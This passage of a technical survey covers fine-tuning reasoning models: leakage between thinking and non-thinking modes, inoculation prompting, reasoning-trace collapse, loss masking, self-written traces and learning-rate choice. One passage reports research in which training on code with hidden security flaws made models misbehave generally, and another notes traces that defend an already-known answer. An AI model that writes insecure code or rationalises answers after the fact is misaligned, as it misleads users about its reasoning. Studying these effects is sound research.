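The researchers trained it on 27,000 reasoning traces and 27,000 direct answers. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong, too long or contained reflection words. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy, tokens per response and reflection words per response in non-thinking mode. The SFT column shows results for the two-phase method from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*.

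| Test | Before training | SFT | Path-Lock Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.5%, 1,813, 0.36 | 83.3%, 1,040, 0.15 | 82.4%, 702, 0.05 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 9,932, 2.06 | 35.3%, 8,665, 6.01 | 44.7%, 4,101, 0.35 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.3%, 445, 0.14 | 46.0%, 2,514, 5.34 | 45.9%, 736, 0.23 |

Separating the weights clearly reduced leakage on the two harder tests, and accuracy in thinking mode on AIME 2024 stayed within about 1.5 points of the SFT model's. But the model lost its original default behaviour. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reasons at length by default, while the new non-thinking mode gives much shorter responses and is 12 to 19 points less accurate on mathematics.

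The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look even better. Non-thinking accuracy on MATH500 was 83.2%, compared with 63.6% for SFT. But the SFT scores match, to two decimal places, those that *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* had already reported for its own recipe. The SFT baseline therefore probably learned from the older NuminaMath answers, although the researchers say both methods used identical data. If so, better answers in the training data could explain much of the gap. GPQA-Diamond is also an exception, because Path-Lock Expert's non-thinking responses there averaged 3,857 tokens, compared with 2,910 for SFT, although they contained no reflection words.

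Some reasoning still leaked into non-thinking responses, especially with base models that already tended strongly to reason. On AIME 2024, Path-Lock Expert produced 0.02 reflection words per non-thinking response when it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.35 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.39 from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. The researchers suspect that the leakage comes from the attention weights, which both modes share.

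### Further training can merge the modes

A switch that works at release can weaken later. Developers often train a hybrid model further with its thinking turned off, hoping to improve its answers without using more computation. Two studies from autumn 2026 found that much of the improvement comes from the thinking mode.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO in non-thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's non-thinking accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses had averaged 2,700 tokens and 1.3 reflection words before training, and averaged 7,200 tokens and 13.0 reflection words afterwards.

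To see whether the model had also changed internally, the researchers gave the original model the same text under both prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Let *v* be the average difference between the two modes and *δ* the average change that training caused in non-thinking mode. The shift towards thinking is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

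which is 0 if training caused no movement in that direction and 1 if it covered the whole distance between the modes. It reached 0.56 in the 8-billion model, 0.40 in the 4-billion model and 0.21 in the smallest.

To test whether the shift in activations caused the better answers, the researchers identified eight dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter model's activations that separate the two modes. While the trained model was generating, they replaced its values in those dimensions with the original model's. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 22% when they replaced eight control dimensions. Putting the trained model's values into the original model transferred half of the gain.

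Multiplying the trained weight changes by three made the model write the marker that closes a thinking block in 51% of its responses, although no block was open. The original model never did this in 1,260 non-thinking responses. No multiple raised accuracy above the 74% that the original model reached by thinking.

The study also found that only a few of the model's attention heads, the units that look back at earlier tokens, attend strongly to the empty block. Stopping the 5% that attend to it most from reading it moved the original 8-billion-parameter model 0.78 of the way to thinking mode, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. Training changed the model partly through the same heads. This fits the suspicion about Path-Lock Expert, which separates the feed-forward weights but leaves attention shared.

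The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not directly favour longer reasoning. But among responses to the same question, correct ones tended to resemble thinking text slightly more than wrong ones did, so rewarding correctness also rewarded reflection. A single training step with the real rewards moved the model towards thinking, while a step with the rewards shuffled among the responses did not.

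*Thinking Leakage* extends the finding to SFT and on-policy self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own responses, and to a model from another developer, MiniCPM4.1-8B. Adding a single "thinking" direction to an untrained model's activations reproduced 92–110% of the best gain from training. Undoing the shift that training had caused along this direction removed 42–79% of the gain in nine trained versions of the three models. Shifting the activations in a random direction had almost no effect.

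At equal accuracy, SFT caused more leakage than GRPO and moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards thinking. GRPO still halved the distance between the two modes in Qwen3-8B. The non-thinking mode moved by 66% of the original distance and the thinking mode by 10%.

Both studies used competition mathematics and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks. The gain that remained may not be new ability either, because leakage could take forms that a single direction doesn't capture. After training in non-thinking mode, a developer should compare the model's accuracy and response length with the original's in both modes. If non-thinking responses have become three times as long, some of the improvement comes from the model reasoning as it would in thinking mode.

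### Why Qwen separated its models, and what developers do now

In April 2025, Qwen presented seamless switching between thinking and non-thinking modes within a single model as a main feature of Qwen3. According to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, Qwen announced on 21 July that, after talking to users and thinking the matter over, it would drop hybrid thinking and train thinking and non-thinking models separately to get the best quality from each. It released the first non-thinking model that day and its thinking counterpart on 25 July (Willison, 2025). Qwen said the non-thinking model never produces thinking blocks. The thinking model's chat template opens the block automatically, so users cannot turn thinking off.

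Junyang Lin, the former head of the Qwen team, gives a fuller explanation in *From reasoning to agentic thinking*. He still thinks hybrid models were the right idea, but writes that "the hard part is data". Business users who need text labelled or rewritten in bulk want short, fast answers in an exact format, while a good thinking model gets its rewards by using more tokens and trying other approaches. Lin admits that the team did not get everything right when it tried to merge the two behaviours and improve its data at the same time.

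Separate models prevent interference between modes, but the developer has to train, store and serve both. Qwen's split into separate models doesn't prove that merging the modes was the problem, because Qwen improved the training in other ways at the same time.

Qwen has since gone back to combined models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026) lists thinking and non-thinking settings for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models it tested, and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to *Thinking Leakage*, OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of a simple switch. Qwen's return to the combined design is weak evidence about how much the newer models leak.

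### Requesting the new pattern during training

An instruction in plain words already has a meaning to the model, unlike an arbitrary marker, whose meaning the model has to learn from the training data. Inoculation prompting adds to the training examples a plain instruction to produce the behaviour they contain, and leaves it out when the model is in use.

The toy calculation shows why this could protect the default. Suppose the instruction "reason at length and check every step" already raises the log-odds of long reasoning from −3 to +2, a probability of about 88%. Training then has to add only 1 to reach +3. If *b* and *w* share that rise equally, *b* ends at −2.5, and the model reasons at length on about 8% of prompts without the instruction, compared with 50% when the marker was meaningless.

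Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model tested without that instruction almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model almost never wrote in capitals but still often used Spanish.

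The method also works when only some of the training examples include the instruction. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples made it reply in French. By analogy, a developer could add an instruction to the long reasoning examples and leave the short ones with ordinary prompts.

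The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model behave badly in general. An instruction that mentioned the flaws prevented most of this, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them had no such effect. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact. Both results support their explanation that when the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, training changes the model less elsewhere.

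The protection is incomplete. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, although this didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models trained on the flawed code still misbehaved when a prompt said "You write insecure code", even though no training example had used those words. This second limit is partly useful for a reasoning pattern, because the developer wants the pattern to be available on request. But a user who only writes "please be careful" might trigger several thousand tokens of reflection.

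Another paper from the same month, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests trying several instructions on the original model and choosing the one that brings out the behaviour most strongly. The paper tested the method only with SFT. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) picked one of three wordings at random for each example, which may make the result depend less on one exact phrase.

These experiments dealt mainly with language, style and misbehaviour, so it is uncertain how well the method would keep long reasoning out of a model's ordinary answers. Testing this takes little extra work because only the training prompts change. A developer can train one model with the instruction and another without it, then compare the length and amount of reflection in their answers to ordinary prompts, and their accuracy on prompts that include the instruction.

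## Fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers that contain no reasoning

Hybrid training and inoculation prompting both need examples of long reasoning, and many developers have none. Li and Debnath (2026) point out in *Preserving the trace* that business records usually contain only results. A support team, for example, records the category of each ticket but not the reason for it. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on such records can cause reasoning-trace collapse, in which the model keeps answering but stops writing complete reasoning traces.

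### Why bare answers teach a model to skip its reasoning

When the training data contains no reasoning, some chat templates still write the opening and closing markers of a reasoning block, with nothing between them. In one customer-support example, Li and Debnath found that this empty block made up three of the nine tokens Qwen3-4B-Thinking had to learn.

The empty reasoning block can have a large effect on the loss. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to closing the block immediately, because it has always reasoned first. The loss on that token is 6.9, compared with 0.69 for an answer token with a probability of 0.5. Although the answers differ, every example contains the same empty block and so pushes the model towards closing it immediately.

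Other templates leave out the reasoning block. The model then learns to start with the answer instead of the block's opening marker, which also removes the reasoning.

The table shows how a developer could format one of Li and Debnath's examples, in which the customer writes "My phone is not on me. How can I use the app?" and the correct category is "lost_or_stolen_phone". Tokens marked "counts" contribute to the loss. Loss masking leaves the tokens marked "masked" in the text but removes them from the loss.

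| Format | Opening marker | Reasoning | Closing marker | "lost_or_stolen_phone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | counts | none | counts | counts |
| Omitted block | absent | absent | absent | counts |
| Masked empty block | masked | none | masked | counts |
| Written trace | counts | "The customer doesn't have the phone, so…" (counts) | counts | counts |
| Masked written trace | masked | the same text (masked) | masked | counts |

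### Collapse on chemistry questions

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each answer included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, made three passes through the data and tested the models every 100 steps.

When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on answers with empty reasoning blocks, its valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell from 73% to about 10% by step 400, before the model had seen every example once, and reached 0% by step 700. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1% over the full run, partly because the model stopped leaving responses unfinished.

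The damage also spread to grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), which was not in the training data. The valid reasoning rate fell from 98.4% to 60.2%, and overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. Accuracy among the validly reasoned responses was still 98.4%, so accuracy among the others was

$$a_u = \frac{0.795 - 0.602 \times 0.984}{1 - 0.602} \approx 0.51$$

Of all responses, 21.7% had an empty reasoning block and 18.2% had a truncated trace. Together, these invalid responses were correct about half the time. If none of the truncated responses were correct, the model answered about 93% of the questions correctly when it left the block empty, and most of the lost accuracy came from reasoning that it started but didn't finish. The 93% doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary for GSM8K, because the model may have skipped it on easier questions or put its working in the answer.

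The collapse also occurs in other subjects and at other model sizes. Qwen3-14B lost its reasoning on chemistry, and Qwen3-8B lost it after training on mathematics or code, usually most severely in the subject it was trained on. *GRADE* (2026), a study of models that assess AI tutors, found empty reasoning after LoRA training too. With thinking turned on, one score fell from 0.72 to 0.22, and the model wrote mathematical solutions instead of the required labels.

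### Empty blocks or omitted blocks

A model can keep or lose its reasoning depending on whether the training answers contain an empty reasoning block or no block. The table gives valid reasoning rates at the end of training, and an asterisk marks the format that each model's own template produces.

| Model | Chemistry, empty | Chemistry, omitted | GSM8K, empty | GSM8K, omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
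| Qwen3-8B | 0%* | 0% | 60%* | 96% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71% | 0%* | 100% | 59%* |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 0%* | 100% | 99%* |
| Olmo-3-7B | 62% | 59%* | 80% | 45%* |

The template's own format was never clearly better than empty blocks, and on GSM8K it was much worse for three of the four models. Empty blocks may have no advantage for Qwen3-8B because it is a hybrid model that already uses them in its non-thinking mode. Training on more of them could teach it to use that mode everywhere, though Twist and colleagues did not test this.

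Olmo-3-7B failed differently from the others, mostly by leaving its reasoning unfinished. In one run with omitted blocks, 55% of its GSM8K responses ended with the reasoning unfinished, but only 0.4% had reached the token limit, so allowing longer responses would not have helped. Olmo's template writes the opening marker itself, so the model may have learned to answer immediately inside the open block and then stop.

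### Masking the empty block

Masking removes the direct reward for writing an empty block. Twist and colleagues tried masking only the block, masking both the block and the prompt (which they call response-only training), and filling the block with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini. Each cell below gives accuracy and the valid reasoning rate. "Plain" means training with the template's own format. Most of the fine-tuned figures are uncertain by about 7 points either way.

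| Model and test | Before | Plain | Block masked | Block and prompt masked | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 29%, 73% | 54%, 0% | 43%, 81% | 45%, 83% | 51%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95%, 98% | 80%, 60% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 32%, 57% | 55%, 0% | 42%, 62% | 39%, 54% | 55%, 98% |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 86%, 94% | 70%, 59% | 72%, 100% | 78%, 99% | 68%, 100% |
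| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 34%, 73% | 54%, 0% | 44%, 75% | 50%, 82% | 45%, 98% |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 95%, 100% | 92%, 99% | 95%, 100% | 93%, 100% | 93%, 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 24%, 84% | 20%, 59% | 21%, 62% | 32%, 71% | 11%, 24% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 97%, 100% | 41%, 45% | 65%, 69% | 50%, 53% | 21%, 22% |

Masking worked best for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, which kept their reasoning on both tests, but it also reduced the gain in chemistry. For Qwen3-8B, much of this reduction came from truncated responses, since the model with the masked block got 52.5% of its validly reasoned responses right, close to the 54.1% it scored after plain training.

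The benefit of masking is less clear for the other two models, Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They normally omit the block, and both masking methods add an empty one, so masking should be compared with training on unmasked empty blocks. With unmasked blocks, Llama-R1-8B had a valid reasoning rate of 71% on chemistry, higher than with either masking method, and Olmo-3-7B scored 75% on GSM8K, compared with 65% and 50% with masking. For these two models, adding the empty block seems to have mattered more than masking it.

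A complete reasoning trace also does not guarantee that a model keeps its original accuracy. With the block masked, Llama-R1-8B reasoned validly on every GSM8K question but scored 72%, 14 points below the original model.

### When masking alone fails

Li and Debnath got much worse results from masking. Both work for Crusoe, a cloud company that sells computing for this kind of training. They trained three models on 900 GSM8K problems, using LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0001, and tested them on new problems from the same set. They also tried combining the mask with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which can be recovered by switching off the matrices LoRA adds. Each table cell gives accuracy and the valid reasoning rate.

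| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5%, 100% | 90.5%, 99% | 90.5%, 100% |
| Bare answers | 34.5%, 0% | 67.0%, 0% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Masking alone | 32.8%, 0% | not possible | not tested |
| Masking and KL penalty | 96.0%, 99% | 66.5%, 30% | 95.5%, 100% |
| Teachers' traces | 94.5%, 100% | 97.2%, 100% | 93.5%, 99% |

With masking alone, the Qwen model did no better than with bare answers. Masking stops the loss from rewarding an empty reasoning block, but the model still learns to answer without reasoning first, and that habit can spread to the start of the response. On a customer-support test with 77 categories, the same method gave a valid reasoning rate of 99.4%, but 99.7% of the "reasoning" was just the category, which the model wrote again after closing the block.

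Li and Debnath suggest that the recovery Twist and colleagues measured may mean less than it seems. This is a fair concern for the chemistry results, since nobody appears to have checked those masked models' traces for repetition. It is less convincing for GSM8K, where the masked Qwen3-8B was as accurate as the original. The two studies also differ in several ways, including Li and Debnath's ten times higher learning rate and the explanations in the chemistry answers. Either of these could explain why masking alone failed in one study and worked in the other.

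The template also changes what masking does. Gemma's template omits the empty block, so there was nothing to mask, and the combined method was only a KL penalty. In gpt-oss, the mask covered a header before the final answer. Li and Debnath conclude that the method needs both masking and the KL penalty, but their evidence about the penalty alone comes from Gemma. They did not test it alone on Qwen, and gpt-oss did well without an empty block to mask.

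A developer can print one complete training example after the template has formatted it to see what a mask would cover. This will also show whether the reasoning traces are missing. Li and Debnath at first trained on bare answers by mistake because the gpt-oss template reads reasoning from a field with a different name, so it ignored their teachers' traces.

### Reasoning written by a teacher

Training on a teacher's reasoning traces restored reasoning in all three of Li and Debnath's models and in three of the four that Twist and colleagues studied. The exception was Olmo-3-7B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 96.5% to 21.1%, lower than after any other kind of training, although 96% of its few validly reasoned responses were correct. In one run, 79% of its responses were truncated even though none had reached the token limit, so the model was stopping in the middle of its reasoning. The teacher's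 traces all had closing markers, and Twist and colleagues have not established why the model stopped early.

A teacher can write its trace with or without access to the correct answer. GPT-5-mini had the answer and summarised how to reach it, which produced usable traces for 90% of the chemistry examples. Li and Debnath gave their three teachers no answers and kept only the traces that reached the correct one. For 1,002 of the 7,809 customer-support examples, no teacher reached the correct answer in six attempts. Many of these depended on the company's own conventions, such as the difference between a fee for a card payment and a fee for a transaction, so the method left out some of the examples the model could have learned most from.

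### Reasoning written by the model itself

A reasoning model can also write the reasoning that is missing from its own training data. AWS's *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* describes this method. Before training, Nova 2 Lite writes a reasoning trace for each example. The developer puts the trace before the original answer and trains the model on both.

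AWS tried two prompts. The basic one gives the model only the question. The guided one also gives the answer and asks the model to reason towards it as if the answer were unknown. A filter then removes mentions of the answer. The table gives accuracy on the new task and on a mathematics test used as a control. The "merged" model averages the weights of the plainly trained model and the original.

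| New task | Before | Plain | Merged | Own traces, basic | Own traces, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 55.4%, 70% | 63.8%, 0% | 60.5%, 8.3% | 66.6%, 67.9% | 65.7%, 59.6% |
| Congressional hearings | 45%, 70% | 61.3%, 6.3% | 59.3%, 70% | 55.4%, 73.8% | 61.3%, 65.8% |
| Scanned invoices | 81.4%, 70% | 88.1%, 9.6% | 82.3%, 70.8% | 86.1%, 67.1% | 87.9%, 67.9% |

Self-written traces preserved most of the mathematics score in every case. The original model scores only 12.9% on that test with reasoning turned off, so the fall to 0–10% after plain training probably reflects lost reasoning more than lost mathematical knowledge. The traces helped less with the new task, where only the medical model did better than with plain training, and basic traces lowered accuracy on the hearings by 6 points.

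The results also cast doubt on a workaround in AWS's *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Nova 2.0 on SageMaker HyperPod*. The guide warns that training on answers without reasoning while reasoning is turned on may remove the model's reasoning. It suggests turning reasoning off during training and back on afterwards, but doesn't promise better results. The plain runs in the table are listed with those settings, and they lost nearly all of their mathematics performance.

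Traces for only some of the examples may not be enough. In another experiment, mathematics accuracy was 66.6% when three quarters of the training examples had traces, 21.7% when half did and 3.3% when a quarter did. When the model's own traces were added to the examples that lacked them, accuracy stayed between 64% and 72%. AWS's decision guide says traces for half of the examples are sufficient, but the 21.7% result contradicts this.

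The sample code also has two problems. It calls the first Nova Lite instead of Nova 2 Lite, and it asks for a justification of the known answer. The resulting sample trace describes "the annotation" as correct, but a model in use has no annotation to discuss. Training on traces like this teaches a model to defend an answer it has not yet worked out.

### Keeping the reasoning without improving the decision

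*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) combined self-written traces with masking. The task was to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. Mendi and Bent measured performance with macro-F1, which gives the two choices equal weight and is 1 for a perfect model.

Training Qwen3-8B on the decision alone raised its score without reasoning from 0.096 to 0.620 but lowered its score with reasoning from 0.536 to 0.367. Mendi and Bent then had the original model reason about each case and kept the traces that led to the right decision. They trained on these traces with the reasoning masked, so that only the decision counted in the loss. The trained model still reasoned on about 99% of test cases, but its decisions did not improve.

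Mendi and Bent attribute this to the choice of examples. They kept only traces that reached the right decision, so the model trained on cases it could already solve. Traces written with the answer in view would cover the harder cases, but they rejected these because such reasoning explains a decision after the fact. A developer who needs better decisions on hard cases may have to accept some of these traces or get traces for those cases from a stronger teacher.

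The mix of training examples also matters. Speaking was right in about 13% of the test cases. When half of the training examples called for speaking, the model spoke too often and its score fell to 0.357. Matching the training mix to the test raised the score to 0.455, still below the original model's. The original and the half-and-half version ranked the cases about equally well when measured independently of their thresholds for speaking, so training had mainly made the model more likely to speak.

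### Reasoning that survives later training

Whether reasoning survives training on bare answers also depends on how the model learned to reason. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base to reason by default, using LoRA and the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Sheikh trained one version on 579 solutions about eight times each, a second on 4,480 solutions once each, and a third on the first version's 579 problems with a new solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of test problems.

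Sheikh trained the same LoRA adapter for 20 more steps on puzzles with answers that contained no reasoning. The version previously trained on repeated solutions fell to 22.5%, while the other two stayed at 94.8% and 94.2%. The last of these had seen the same few problems as the repeated version, so the damage came from repeating the solution text. Ordinary training on everyday instructions did less harm, lowering the repeated version from 95.4% to 86.0%.

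Sheikh opened the reasoning block for the model, so these scores measure its ability once the block is open. A version that scores 94% may no longer open the block by itself on ordinary prompts.

Repetition seems to make the adapter easier to disturb. If the adapter adds *BA* to the original weights, a small training step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta(BA) \approx B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A$$

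Each step therefore moves the weights further when the matrices are larger. After training on repeated solutions, the matrix that starts at zero was about twice as large as after training on each solution once, and later steps moved the weights about 1.6 times as far. Sheikh treats this as a possible but undemonstrated explanation.

Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one protected the repeated version during training on everyday instructions, where it scored 96.2%. It did not protect any of the three versions during training on the puzzles with no reasoning in their answers. They scored 3.5%, 13.3% and 35.4%, although Sheikh ran these tests with different software. When training continued on the old adapter, replacing 6.25% of each batch with the original solutions raised the repeated version's score after the puzzles from 22.5% to 55.8%.

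The effect went in the same direction in repeated runs, in a 35-billion-parameter model and in another model family, but its size varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions. The puzzle training was also a deliberately harsh test, with a learning rate 30 times that of the chemistry experiments. A developer who expects the model to be trained further should still avoid repeating the same solutions many times, and should test the model again after the next training stage.

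### What to try, in order

1. **Decide whether the model needs to reason.** On the customer-support test with fixed categories, Li and Debnath's Qwen model scored 93.3% after training on bare answers, 89.0% with masking and a KL penalty, and 83.3% with teachers' traces. But when the test included categories missing from the training data, the bare-answer model scored 68.7%, below the original's 72.0%. Bare answers make sense if the categories won't change, the model has no other job and nobody needs to read its reasoning.
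2. **Print a formatted example.** If it contains an empty block, mask the block. If it doesn't, compare short runs with and without one.
3. **Start with masking at a low learning rate.** It needs no new data. The developer should measure the valid reasoning rate every 100 steps, on old tasks as well as the new one, and read some traces to check that they don't just repeat the answer.
4. **Add a KL penalty** if the reasoning still disappears or becomes repetition.
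5. **Have the original model write traces** if masking doesn't work or the new task itself needs reasoning. Start with only the question in the prompt, and show the answer only for examples the model gets wrong. Remove traces that refer to an answer already given.
6. **Use a stronger teacher for the examples that remain.** AWS found that traces from the larger Nova 2 Pro improved the new task but reduced general performance, and Olmo-3-7B did worst with a teacher, so a short trial should come before paying for a full set of traces.

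## Choosing the learning rate, the batch size and the weights to change

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used in each step. A developer who chooses both based only on results on the new task can lose a large part of the model's earlier ability for almost no extra gain on that task. A difference in learning rate may be one reason why masking preserved reasoning for Twist and colleagues but not for Li and Debnath.

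### One question out of 97

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools, with two passes through 4,046 examples. The table compares two of their settings.

| Learning rate, batch size | Tool use | Instruction following | Average of six earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| 0.00005, 64 | 67.4% | 40.1% | 54.3% |
| 0.00001, 16 | 66.3% | 69.9% | 63.5% |

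The gentler setting gained 1.03 points less on the tool-use test, a difference of one question out of 97, and kept 9.27 more points of earlier performance. A developer who looked only at tool use would still pick the first setting.

With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, a model sometimes learns the new task better and also loses less of its other abilities. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 128, the model gained 9.3 points and lost 33.0 points elsewhere. With a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing. With reinforcement learning (GRPO), it gained 12.0 points and lost 1.2.

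Small batches help at low learning rates because they allow more training steps per pass through the data. Two passes through the tool-use examples take about 506 steps with batches of 16 but only 126 with batches of 64. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task and caused no more forgetting. A third pass at a low rate helped only slightly, and two passes at a higher rate helped more.

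### SFT against self-distillation

The main experiment covered three new tasks: chemistry questions, tool use and the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Joshi and colleagues tested 21 settings, combining seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, and ran each setting with three random seeds. They measured retention in nine categories: coding, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts.

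The table compares SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own responses, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. It shows the points gained on the new task and the average points lost elsewhere. One column shows results for the setting with the highest joint utility (gain plus retention), and the other for the setting with the highest gain.

| Task and method | Chosen by joint utility | Chosen by gain alone |
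|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | +34.6, −1.4 | +36.8, −8.5 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | +37.0, −3.2 | +38.3, −6.4 |
| Tool use, SFT | +28.5, −2.8 | the same |
| Tool use, self-distillation | +28.5, −2.1 | the same |
| Bar exam, SFT | +23.3, −9.9 | the same |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | +26.7, −5.4 | +26.8, −8.5 |

On chemistry and tool use, SFT and self-distillation were within a point of each other in joint utility. On the bar exam, self-distillation scored 21.3 and SFT scored 13.4. With a forgetting budget of 2 points, both methods made small gains on the bar exam (7.3 points for SFT and 8.6 for self-distillation). Raising the budget to 3 points increased self-distillation's gain to 18.5 points but left SFT's at 7.3. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern. However, the bar-exam gains partly measure recall, because many test questions are reworded training questions.

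In the bar exam experiment, the 7B model's mathematics score fell from 72.3% to 52.9% after SFT but only to 70.0% after self-distillation. Both methods lowered instruction following from 73.3% to about 50%. A badly chosen learning rate also did less harm with self-distillation. However, self-distillation took about 1.9 times as much computing as SFT, and retention still had to be checked.

The SFT setting chosen for chemistry lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average, but instruction following fell by 9 points and coding rose by almost 6.

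### Finding a setting with four tests

Testing 21 settings is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search for SFT:

1. Train with the smallest batch size, 16, and the middle learning rate, 0.00003.
2. If the average of the earlier abilities has fallen by more than 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher rates. Repeat until no rates remain, which takes three tests in total.
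3. Take the setting with the highest joint utility and test the same rate with batches of 32. If this is better, search the rates again at that batch size. If not, stop.

When applied to the results of the finished sweep, this procedure needed four settings per task, because the larger batch never helped. It found the best of the 21 settings for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam was 2.72 points of joint utility below the best.

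The 2-point limit probably explains why the search missed the best bar-exam rate. That rate was 0.00005, which the search would have tried next if it had moved up from 0.00003. It must have moved down instead, because the first run had already lost more than 2 points. A developer who would accept a larger loss for a larger gain should raise the limit before starting.

The search still requires testing earlier abilities after every run. Joshi and colleagues examined whether the size of the weight changes, measured in several ways, or the training loss on the new task could be used to detect forgetting with less computation. Neither differed noticeably between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting.

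### Lower rates and lighter tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a paper later published at the ICLR 2026 conference, had already argued for small learning rates. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on clinical calculations with written reasoning. Their theory gives an upper limit on the damage:

$$\text{damage} \le k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

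Here Δ is the improvement on the new task, *λ* is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. For the same improvement, smaller steps lower the limit. The largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per example to which the model assigns very low probability. An example with 100 times as many such tokens would therefore need steps a tenth of the size. This suggests that long reasoning traces need lower learning rates than bare labels, although a limit of this kind predicts the direction of an effect better than its size.

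Unlikely tokens also cause the largest updates, so Lin and colleagues reduce their weight in the loss. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TALR}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t \log p_t, \qquad w_t = \max\left(p_t^{1/\tau},\, w_{\min}\right)$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the batch and $p_t$ is the model's probability for token *t*. The weights are recalculated at every step but treated as constants when computing the update. *τ* is the median of the examples' average losses in the batch. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses TALR as a baseline, sets the minimum weight at 0.01. If *τ* is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81. A token with a probability of 0.05 would have a weight of 0.0025, but the minimum raises it to 0.01.

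The table averages the results over the three models. "Earlier abilities" covers instruction following, grade-school mathematics and coding.

| Training | Clinical calculations | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| SFT at 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| TALR at 0.000001 | 50.1% | 71.7% |
| SFT at 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| TALR at 0.000005 | 54.2% | 50.2% |

At a learning rate of 0.000005, TALR reduces the loss of earlier ability, but lowering the rate works much better. Plain SFT at 0.000001 scored less than a point below TALR at 0.000005 on the new task and kept 19 more points of earlier ability.

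TALR may also be poorly suited to teaching a new reasoning pattern. For a model that reasons briefly, the unlikely tokens in a long trace probably include the "Wait" or "Alternatively" that begins a check. Reducing their weight would protect the default partly by making the new pattern harder to learn. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces the weight of tokens where the model is confident about what comes next, particularly where the training example continues differently. This method could have the same drawback, since a model may be very confident that its answer is finished when the example continues with "Wait".

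### When the new material is unfamiliar

Low learning rates can prevent a model from learning facts it has never seen. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the biographies of 200 invented authors. Each cell gives accuracy on questions about these invented authors and the average change, in points, on four general tests.

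| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 52.8% |
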